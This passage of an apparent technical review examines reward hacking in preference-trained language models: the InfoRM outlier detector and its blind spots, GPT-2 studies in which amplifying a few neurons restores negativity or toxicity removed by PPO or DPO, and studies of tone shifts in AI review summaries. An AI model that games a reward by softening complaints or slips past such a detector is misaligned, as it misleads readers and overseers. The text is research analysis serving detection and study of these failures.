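To detect reward hacking, Miao and colleagues collect InfoRM's representations of answers from the model before reward training, and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. For a new answer with representation s, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

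This measures distance in units of normal variation. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An answer 2 above the mean on the first number is one standard deviation away, so d² is 1. An answer 2 above the mean on the second is four standard deviations away, so d² is 16, although the ordinary distance is the same.

If the representations of normal answers follow a multivariate normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the representation has numbers. Each answer's p-value is then the chance that a normal answer would have a d² at least as large. For a representation of two numbers, the p-value is about 0.61 for the first answer and 0.0003 for the second. The detector flags answers with p below 0.01, and the share of answers it flags is the Mahalanobis outlier probability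 (MOP).

Miao and colleagues tested the method with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 data sets. The answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay much farther from the mean than other answers written after reward training. With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. On two data sets, stopping training when the detector flagged hacking gave better results than a KL penalty.

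They also penalised the distance during training, and MOP then stayed low. That alone is weak evidence of less hacking, because MOP measures the same distance that training penalised. GPT-4's judgments are better evidence, since it found fewer hacked answers and preferred the resulting model. Both the measure and the penalty depend on the bottleneck, because outliers in a standard reward model's representations didn't reliably correspond to hacking.

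### The summarisation results

The conference version of the work, *InfoRM* (2024), includes results for summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared summaries from a model trained with InfoRM with those from other models, judging each pair in both orders. The percentages in the table are for the InfoRM-trained model.

| Opponent | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 73.1 | 17.3 | 9.5 |
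| Standard reward model | 70.4 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 68.6 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| Several reward models combined | 61.4 | 28.1 | 10.5 |
| One reward model averaged from several | 63.1 | 18.6 | 18.3 |

InfoRM did almost as well against the standard reward model as against no reward training, which suggests that the standard reward barely improved the summaries. In the later version, Miao and colleagues also found that InfoRM did better on this task, and that the distance penalty improved results further.

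These are good results for summary quality as judged by GPT-4, though the earlier paper notes that the win rates depend on how the GPT-4 prompt is worded. They don't show that InfoRM preserves complaints, because the reward came from general human preferences, with no sentiment or toxicity classifier, and nobody compared the tone of the summaries with that of the posts. The Reddit posts also aren't among the 15 data sets used to test the later detector.

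### False alarms and misses

With a threshold of 0.01, the detector flags about 1% of normal answers by design. In a batch of 2,000 summaries, that means about 20 false alarms even if the model hasn't changed. Chance alone could put MOP anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.4%. If 40 of the summaries were gamed and the detector flagged them all, a third of its roughly 60 flags would be false alarms.

The real false alarm rate may be higher than 1%. Miao and colleagues leave out the original model's most extreme answers before estimating the mean and covariance, so that the normal distribution fits. This makes the model's answers look less varied than they are, so some ordinary answers will look like outliers. A developer can measure the false alarm rate by running the detector on fresh outputs from the original model.

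Missed cases of hacking are the bigger worry for a positivity reward. GPT-4's instructions defined hacking as severe repetition, excessive caution or straying from the question. A fluent summary that calls a leaking kettle "smart-looking" does none of these, so the experiments don't test whether the detector would flag it. The detector also relies on the reward model's representation of each summary. If the softened summary's representation is much the same as that of an honest summary of a mild complaint, the softened summary will not stand out.

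The detector could also miss a consistent change of tone if the representation contains many numbers. Suppose training moves every summary by three standard deviations in a single direction and changes nothing else. The detector would flag about 55% of the summaries if the representation had two numbers, but only about 4% if it had 128, because random variation in the other 127 directions hides the shift. Miao and colleagues apply an extra mapping to the representations to make hacked answers stand out, which may reduce this problem. A developer who already suspects tone could avoid the problem by measuring the shift along one direction, such as the average difference between the representations of cheerful and flat versions of the same summaries.

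### Inside a GPT-2 trained to be positive

*Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (Anand and Getzen, 2024) examines the internals of a language model trained with a sentiment reward, rather than those of the reward model. Its set-up is close to the tutorial in the first section, using PPO to train a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Training raised the mean sentiment of the model's output on held-out prompts from 0.27 to 0.80.

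Each layer of GPT-2 contains a block of several thousand neurons. Neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines when it activates, and a value vector vᵢ, which it contributes when it does. If x is the network's internal state at that point, the block adds to it

Σ mᵢ · vᵢ, where mᵢ = σ( kᵢ · x )

The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If a neuron's value vector points in a similar direction to a word's vector, activating the neuron makes that word more likely.

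Anand and Getzen trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell negative reviews from positive ones using the network's internal state. They then picked the neurons whose value vectors pointed most nearly in the probe's negative direction. The words closest to one of these neurons were "useless", "mediocre" and "worthless", and those closest to another were "bad", "horrendous" and "problematic". After PPO, each neuron they list still had the same closest words.

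Almost all the weights that changed had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original values, where 1 means the same direction. For vectors of equal length, that is a difference of at most 2% of their length. A change this small can still substantially affect a neuron's input. Two unrelated vectors of 768 numbers, the width of the smallest GPT-2, typically have a cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.036. If a key vector and a state are related that loosely, changing the key vector by 2% in just the right direction can alter the neuron's input by more than half its usual size. Small changes in many neurons can also add up from layer to layer.

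Anand and Getzen next multiplied the key vectors of the most negative neurons by 10, which made them respond far more strongly whenever they were active. Mean sentiment fell from 0.80 to 0.43, undoing about 70% of the gain from training. They say PPO learned a "wrapper" that avoids the negative neurons without removing them.

The evidence for that description is mixed. The network promoted negative words less overall after training, but some of the negative neurons became more active, which simple avoidance wouldn't explain. Anand and Getzen don't report amplifying the same neurons in the original GPT-2, or amplifying randomly chosen ones. Without those comparisons, it is hard to say whether the drop to 0.43 is specific to the PPO-trained model or would happen in any GPT-2. They tried adding a reward for changing ten of the negative weights, but found no setting that altered the weights enough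 while keeping the output stable. The work was a course project with one small model, so it is best treated as a pilot study.

### The same question for toxicity

Anand and Getzen modelled their study on *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), in which Lee, Bai and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO to be less toxic. The training used 24,576 pairs of continuations, each with one ordinary and one deliberately toxic. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, training lowered the average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.208. Like Anand and Getzen, Lee and colleagues found that every part of the network had barely changed.

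Lee and colleagues traced the effect to small shifts in the value vectors of many neurons in earlier layers. Together, the shifts moved the network's internal state out of the regions that activate the toxic neurons, but the toxic neurons were still there. When the researchers multiplied the key vectors of just seven of them by 10, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. Perplexity stayed at 23.3, so this hadn't damaged the model's general ability to predict text.

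In one of their examples, the original GPT-2 completed "You are such a piece of" with an obscenity, while the trained model turned the insult into a compliment by continuing with "work" and then "I have been a fan of your work". This would be harmless in a story, but the same substitution in a summary of an abusive review would reverse the review's meaning.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. The value vectors before and after training again had a cosine similarity of 0.99. But the results gave little support to the explanation based on toxic neurons. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO values. If DPO worked mainly by reducing those neurons' activations, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect. The table gives average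 toxicity scores from Detoxify.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |

DPO had instead shifted neurons throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of these shifts reduced toxicity, and the rest increased it. Changing all the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity brought it to between 0.138 and 0.278, close to DPO's results or better, partly because this left out the neurons that had increased it.

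The two papers are compatible on what amplification does. Amplifying seven neurons can make GPT-2 abusive even if DPO's effect came mostly from changes elsewhere in the network. So Anand and Getzen's successful amplification doesn't show that PPO worked by avoiding the neurons they amplified. Yang and colleagues studied only DPO and toxicity, so their results on larger models can't confirm the finding about PPO and sentiment.

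### Does the trained model only sound positive?

Intact negative weights don't necessarily mean that a model has learned only to sound positive. Yang and colleagues come close to drawing that conclusion about toxicity when they write that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked". They infer that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring the toxicity back, although they didn't test this on the larger models.

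A trained model's remaining ability to produce abuse is a reasonable safety concern, because someone with access to the weights might restore the behavior. But it doesn't help much in deciding whether a reward has been gamed. The formula for the optimal model implies that anything the reference model could write remains possible after training, whether the reward is perfect or flawed. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL term in the objective made the changes so small and widespread, and a developer would include that term whatever the reward measured.

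A good summariser also needs its negative neurons, because a model that could no longer produce "useless" or "worthless" could not report an angry review faithfully. These weights should also survive in a summariser trained to match the tone of its sources, and amplifying them would probably make its summaries more negative. Intact weights are therefore compatible with both honest and gamed summaries. The GPT-2 experiments show that very small updates can change a model's tone dramatically, but they cannot separate tone from content, because a model that continues a film review has no source to misrepresent.

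An experiment could test whether a positivity reward changes only what a summariser writes or also how it processes the review. The developer would train one copy of the summariser with a positivity reward and another with a reward for matching the source. While both copies summarise the same reviews, the developer would run a probe for a particular fact, such as whether a kettle burned the customer. If the probe still detects the burn in the first copy as it writes "a charming kettle", the network represents the complaint but leaves it out of the summary. If the probe works only on the second copy, the positivity reward has probably changed how the model processes the review as well. A fact can be detectable in a network without affecting its output, so the developer could also strengthen the signal for the burn and check whether the burn reappears in the summary.

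## Do summarisers in use make their sources more positive or more neutral?

Outsiders cannot probe most summarisers in use, because the companies that run them keep the weights and training private. But outsiders can still compare the tone of the summaries with that of the sources. Researchers who have done this have found shifts in different directions. On TripAdvisor and the Chinese platform Weibo, summaries were more positive than their sources. When researchers gave Amazon reviews to off-the-shelf language models, the summaries lost praise more often than they gained it. Another group compared summarisers before and after preference training and found that the tone became flatter.

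### Amazon reviews and news interviews

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports that summaries changed the sentiment of their sources in 26.42% of cases, averaged over six models and two kinds of text. The first version of the study, from July 2025, reported 21.86% for four models (GPT-3.5-turbo, two Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini) on 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. The average rose because the later version added Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, after a peer reviewer asked about other models. These two models changed the sentiment of reviews in 27.8% and 26.5% of cases, and of interviews in 45.9% and 41.9%. For reviews alone, the six-model average is about 22%. All six models are small or outdated by the standards of late 2026, and newer summarisers may behave differently.

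These rates count changes in any direction, but Alessa and colleagues also give the direction for the first four models. The most common change to reviews was from positive to neutral, which affected 6.2% to 7.4% of reviews with three of the models and 21.2% with Phi-3-mini. Changes to interviews were mostly from negative to neutral (8.9% to 13.1% of interviews) or from neutral to negative (7.3% to 8.6%). In the table, which adds up their figures, a summary counts as more positive if its label moved from negative to neutral or positive, or from neutral to positive.

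| Model | Reviews: more positive | Reviews: more negative | Interviews: more positive | Interviews: more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

A strong positivity reward should produce rows with many moves up and few down. For reviews, the two nearly cancel in three of the models, and Phi-3-mini has far more moves down than up. For interviews, moves up slightly outnumber moves down, but only GPT-3.5-turbo and Phi-3-mini show a difference larger than chance would often produce with 1,000 texts.

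The review figures don't rule out a tendency to soften complaints, because they are shares of all 1,000 reviews and so depend on how many positive and negative reviews the sample contained. GPT-3.5-turbo toned down positive reviews in 7.6% of all cases and made negative ones more positive in 5.3%. If 60% of the reviews were positive and 25% negative (invented figures), it changed 13% of the positive reviews and 21% of the negative ones. The model was more likely to change a negative review than a positive one if the sample had more than about 1.4 positive reviews for every negative one. That is quite possible, since customers usually leave far more positive reviews than negative ones.

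The sample may have been unusual, though. The July version describes the reviews as randomly selected, but Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers they had used the 1,000 longest reviews that fit the models' input limit. Long reviews probably mix praise and criticism more than short ones do, and the classifier had to give each text a single label.

In one of their examples, a customer praises a tablet's apps, wallpapers and price, complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and ends by returning it. The classifier called the review neutral and GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative, so the pair counts as a change of framing. The summary mentions the apps and the customisation, lists several faults and says that the customer will return the tablet. A shopper could reasonably think that this conveys the customer's verdict better than the label "neutral" does.

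Another peer reviewer objected that the study has no human-written summaries for comparison. Anyone who reduces a long, mixed review to three sentences may make it more positive or more negative. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they could not say whether people would do better or worse, and replied that they aimed to inform decisions about deploying language models.

They also tested 18 ways to reduce the problems they had measured. For Llama-3-8B's review summaries, making negative words less likely during generation lowered the rate of framing changes the most, from 14.5% to 13.6%. The difference of nine reviews in 1,000 is well within chance. The method is also an odd choice for a model that mostly toned down praise. A developer who chose a method by the framing-change fraction alone could end up with a more positive summariser and mistake it for a more faithful one.

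### The buying experiment

Press coverage of the same study gave the impression that language models make reviews more positive. UC San Diego's own release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, describes the bias in the summaries as "a positive framing". The trade publication Quirk's repeated this in *Chatbots introduce positive bias to review summaries*. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reported the overall rate of sentiment changes as if it applied only to customer reviews.

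The positive framing comes from a separate experiment, in which 70 people read either reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the original reviews. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more. However, Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that they had used summaries in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review positive. UC San Diego likewise says that the researchers chose examples with extreme changes. The experiment therefore tests how misleadingly positive summaries affect readers, but it can't show how often models write them.

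In the July figures, each of the four models turned a neutral or negative review positive in 3.7% to 4.0% of cases. If such a summary raised the chance of a purchase by 31 percentage points, as in the experiment, and every other summary had no effect, replacing all the reviews with summaries would raise the purchase rate by a little over one percentage point. Purchases might even fall, because summaries that turned praise neutral were more common and might discourage buyers.

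The widely quoted "32% more likely" is also a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, 84% is about 60% higher than 52%.

The effect of the selected summaries is probably real, because the gap is so large, but the reported chi-squared value of 78 overstates the certainty. The test assumes that all answers are independent, yet the value implies around 700 answers if the two groups were of equal size, or about ten per person. The summaries also differed from the reviews in length, so some readers may have reacted to having less to read. A third group, reading summaries that kept the tone of the review, would separate the effect of tone from that of length.

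Zhang (2026), in *AI Summarization and Customer Decision-Making in E-Commerce*, a Princeton thesis, reports a different result in a simulated shopping task, where people who felt positive about AI bought significantly less often when they saw AI summaries of reviews. The summaries did not significantly improve anyone's estimates of price or save time. Zhang was testing whether summaries help shoppers judge a product, while the San Diego team was testing the effect of a shift in tone, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Zhang's result does make it unsafe to assume that review summaries in general increase sales.

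### Summaries on Weibo

*Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a positive lean can arise before a model starts writing. In 2024 Weibo began to offer AI summaries of users' posts under trending hashtags. For 2,421 hashtags, Liu and Zhang collected the summaries, the 22,172 posts that the system had selected to summarise and 644,485 posts under the same hashtags. They found that the system based each summary on a small selection of posts, on average about 9 out of 266.

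The selected posts were more positive than the full set of posts, and the summaries were more positive than the selected posts. Because of this selection, even a perfectly faithful summariser would have made the discussion seem more positive than it was. A platform could favour positive posts for reasons unrelated to the language model, such as popularity or moderation rules.

Timing may account for part of the first difference. Liu and Zhang collected posts up to three days after a hashtag last appeared on Weibo's list of trending searches, so some posts may be newer than the summary. If people grew angrier as a story developed, an early sample would look too positive even if the system had chosen it at random. The second difference, between the selected posts and the summary, is closer to what a positivity reward would cause. But comparing texts cannot show how Weibo trained its model,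 or whether it instructed the model to use a pleasant tone.

Liu and Zhang also tested whether the summaries affected the sentiment of later posts. Weibo had added summaries to only some hashtags, so they compared how sentiment changed over time under 2,209 hashtags with a summary and 2,728 without one. They analysed positive and negative summaries separately and found no significant effect of either. At the time, users had to open the hashtag, scroll down to a folded summary and click on it, so many of the people posting may never have read one.

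### Hotel summaries on TripAdvisor

The slide deck *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) reports the largest positive shift. It compares TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels in 21 US cities with 96,630 customer reviews. On a scale from −1 to 1, the summaries scored 0.94 on average and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels rated around 2.5 to 3 stars and fell towards zero at 5 stars. It was also larger for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen conclude that the summaries soften criticism where shoppers most need it, and suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission investigate.

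Their measure could produce much of this gap even if the summaries were faithful. They used VADER, a tool that looks up the emotional strength of each word in a dictionary, makes adjustments for things such as negation, and adds up the results. It then converts the total, x, to a score between −1 and 1:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

The score rises steeply at first and then levels off near 1, so a text with much more praise than criticism scores almost as high as one with praise alone. Suppose 88% of a hotel's reviews score 0.94 and the other 12% score −0.94, for an average of 0.71. A summary with seven favourable words worth 2 points each and one unfavourable word worth −2 has a total of 12 and scores 0.95. The gap is as large as the one Quan and Shen measured, even though the summary has about the same balance of praise and criticism as the reviews.

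The same effect would make the gap disappear at 5 stars, where no bad reviews pull the average down. It would not obviously explain why the gap was larger for hotels with few reviews, so part of the gap may be real softening. Scoring individual sentences from both the reviews and the summaries would reduce the problem, because few sentences contain enough emotional words to reach the flat part of the curve.

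Quan and Shen offer two possible causes. Developers train language models to be helpful and safe, which may make them positive by default, and they may revert to this default when they have few reviews to summarise. Quan and Shen test neither idea in their slides. They compare one platform's summaries with its reviews, but do not compare models trained in different ways.

### Flatter tone after preference training

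Researchers have to compare the same summariser before and after training to find out whether training changes its tone. Krasitskii and colleagues made this comparison using a reward learned from human preferences (see the section on forms of gaming). The table gives the results from *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (August 2026), in which they varied β.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from SFT |
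|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | none | 0.210 | |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

The paper summarises these falls as 30–40% for PPO and 25–30% for DPO, but none of the three PPO results in its table lies between 30% and 40%.

Still, variance fell in all six settings, and two other measures are consistent with this. The divergence between the sentiment of sources and summaries rose from 0.082 after SFT to 0.145 after PPO at a β of 0.1, so the summaries moved away from the tone of their sources. The small set of human ratings from the same study, which doesn't depend on a sentiment classifier, also suggests a flatter tone.

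Krasitskii and colleagues kept only sources with a clear positive or negative tone. Such sources have little room to become more emotional when summarised, so most changes in tone will be towards neutral. In the interviews that Alessa and colleagues used, many neutral sources became negative. A study that leaves out neutral sources will miss such changes and may make summarisation look more neutralising than it is. Leaving them out doesn't explain the difference between SFT and PPO, because both models summarised the same kind of source.

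### Can the KL penalty explain the flattening?

Krasitskii and colleagues blame the KL penalty, although a larger β should keep the trained model closer to the more emotional SFT model. The formula for the optimal model proves this for ideal training. Write t for 1/β, so that the optimal model π_t is proportional to π_ref · exp(t · r). Its divergence from the reference model is

KL( π_t ‖ π_ref ) = t · E_t[r] − log Z_t

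where E_t[r] is the model's average reward and Z_t is the normalising constant. As t increases, E_t[r] grows at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, Var_t(r), and log Z_t grows at the rate E_t[r]. The divergence therefore grows at the rate

E_t[r] + t · Var_t(r) − E_t[r] = t · Var_t(r)

which is never negative. Raising β lowers t, so it always brings the optimal model closer to the reference model or leaves it where it was. With a large enough β, the two write the same summaries, and the sentiment variance has to return to 0.210.

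The measured trend isn't strictly impossible, since the variance could fall and then rise as optimisation increases. Light optimisation might make the summaries neutral, and heavier optimisation might then favour emotional summaries that the SFT model rarely wrote but that score even higher. The three PPO runs would then all lie on one side of the dip. But the reward would be causing the flattening, since a penalty alone would reproduce the SFT model.

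The trend may also arise because real training stops far from the optimum, or because the runs with a small β produced more erratic text, which would spread out the sentiment scores. DPO shows a trend in the same direction, which is puzzling because a larger β should keep that model closer to its starting point as well. The trend has no good explanation yet, but runs with a β of 1 or 5 would help, as would a report of how far each model moved from its starting point.

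The penalty compares the trained model with the reference (SFT) model, so it doesn't discourage a rare word that both use equally rarely. If the SFT model has a 1% chance of writing "appalling" at some point in a summary, and training lowers that to 0.1%, the penalty pushes the chance back up towards 1%. This conflicts with the reasoning of Krasitskii and colleagues, who say that the penalty suppresses rare words and that emotional words are often rare.

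Their other evidence is an attribution analysis, which tries to divide responsibility for changes in emotional words among three parts of the training objective: the reward, the KL penalty and PPO's limit on the size of each update. They report that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative attribution on emotional words. But in their table, the positive and negative figures add up to 1 for each part separately, so 82% is the negative share of the KL penalty's own attribution. The negative shares were 58% for the reward and 75% for the update limit.

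The penalty's share of all the suppression depends on each part's total, which isn't in the table. If the three totals were equal, the penalty would account for 0.82 / (0.58 + 0.82 + 0.75), or about 38%.

In the companion paper from June 2026, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, Krasitskii and colleagues attribute 62% of the suppression to the KL penalty, 28% to the reward and 10% to the update limit. The 62% figure doesn't show that the penalty made the summaries flatter than before. The reward's average attribution is positive for both positive words (0.42) and negative words (0.40), while the penalty's is negative for both (−0.31 and −0.34). One would expect that pattern if the reward were making emotional words more common and the penalty were limiting the increase. But the trained model would then use more emotional words than the SFT model did, and its summaries were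 in fact flatter.

The attribution formula printed in both papers is also a problem, because it should give every token in a summary the same score. It measures how the KL term changes with the log probability of each token. The log probability of a summary is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the rate of change is 1 for every token, whether the word is "appalling" or "the". The reported scores differ between emotional and neutral words, so the researchers presumably calculated something else, and it is unclear what the scores measure.

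### The multilingual results and the proposed remedy

In a companion paper, Krasitskii and colleagues tested whether the flattening occurs in other languages. They machine-translated their data to cover eight languages and found lower sentiment variance in the summaries than in the sources in all eight. The variance fell from 0.72 to 0.54 in English and from 0.64 to 0.40 in Hungarian. They suggest that languages with many word endings lose more emotion because emotional words take more forms, so each form is rarer. They acknowledge that translation may also have changed the tone.

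The August paper repeats the claim about Finnish and Hungarian, but its figures suggest the opposite. After PPO, the variance was 0.121 in English, 0.163 in Finnish and 0.175 in Hungarian, so the English summaries were the most uniform in tone. The table gives no values from before training, so the variance in Finnish and Hungarian could have started higher and fallen further. Either way, the evidence for a difference between languages is weak. For DPO, the companion paper gives a variance of 0.138, which matches none of the three settings in the August paper.

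As a remedy, both papers propose a weaker KL penalty on emotional words. The program multiplies the penalty by 1 − γ for each token that carries sentiment and leaves it unchanged for the rest. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, emotional words have an effective β of 0.05. The August results are as follows:

| Training | Sentiment variance | Divergence from sources | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.210 | 0.082 | 35.8 |
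| PPO, β = 0.1 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 36.8 |
| Same, with γ = 0.3 | 0.158 | 0.112 | 36.5 |
| Same, with γ = 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.105 | 36.3 |

Krasitskii and colleagues describe this as an 18% to 22% reduction in drift, but don't explain how they calculated it. By their variance figures, the remedy with γ at 0.3 restored 42% of the variance that PPO had removed, and with γ at 0.5 it restored 52%. The human ratings also rose, from 2.1 for ordinary PPO to 2.9, but stayed below the 3.4 for SFT.

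The remedy restored some emotion, but simply using a β of 0.05 for every word did at least as well. It gave a variance of 0.184, higher than either version of the remedy, with almost the same ROUGE-L score (36.2). As in the original trend, loosening the tie to the SFT model made the summaries more emotional even though the SFT model is the more emotional one, and this remains unexplained.

Lowering the penalty on emotional words could do harm if a developer combined it with a positivity reward. Suppose a cheerful word raises the classifier's score by 0.3. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.1, the formula for the optimal model multiplies the odds of the version with that word by e³, or about 20. If the developer halves the penalty on emotional words, the factor becomes roughly e⁶, or about 400. A lower penalty lets the reward influence emotional wording more, so it helps only if the reward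 favours the right emotions.

### What could have caused the shifts?

None of these studies shows that a positivity or non-toxicity reward caused the change in tone. Krasitskii and colleagues used a known reward, but it was based on general human preferences. Alessa and colleagues tested finished models that had been trained in several ways, and the studies of Weibo and TripAdvisor compared texts without information about how the models were trained. A positivity reward could explain the positive lean on those two platforms, but so could a biased selection of sources or a prompt asking for a friendly tone.

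Summaries may also shift in tone because models draw unevenly on the source. Alessa and colleagues split each source into three parts and measured how similar the summary was to each. For all the models they tested, summaries resembled the beginning more than the middle. They counted a summary as biased towards the beginning if the difference exceeded 0.05 on their similarity scale. Among review summaries, between 5.4% and 7.6% of those by the first four models met this threshold, as did 19.6% and 23.7% of those by the two models they added later. A summary that relies on the opening will be too positive if the customer begins with praise and ends with complaints, and too negative if the order is reversed. The average shift would then depend on how people write reviews, even without a reward for tone.

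A neutral shift can also have several causes. The comparison with SFT suggests that preference training is one, but a summariser may also lose emotion by leaving out the sentences in which a customer vents. Researchers could separate these causes using open models with published checkpoints from before and after preference training. If both checkpoints summarised the same 1,000 reviews, any difference in tone would come from the training between them. To attribute that difference to a positivity reward in particular, researchers would still need to retrain the model without that reward, which is the last step of the comparison protocol.
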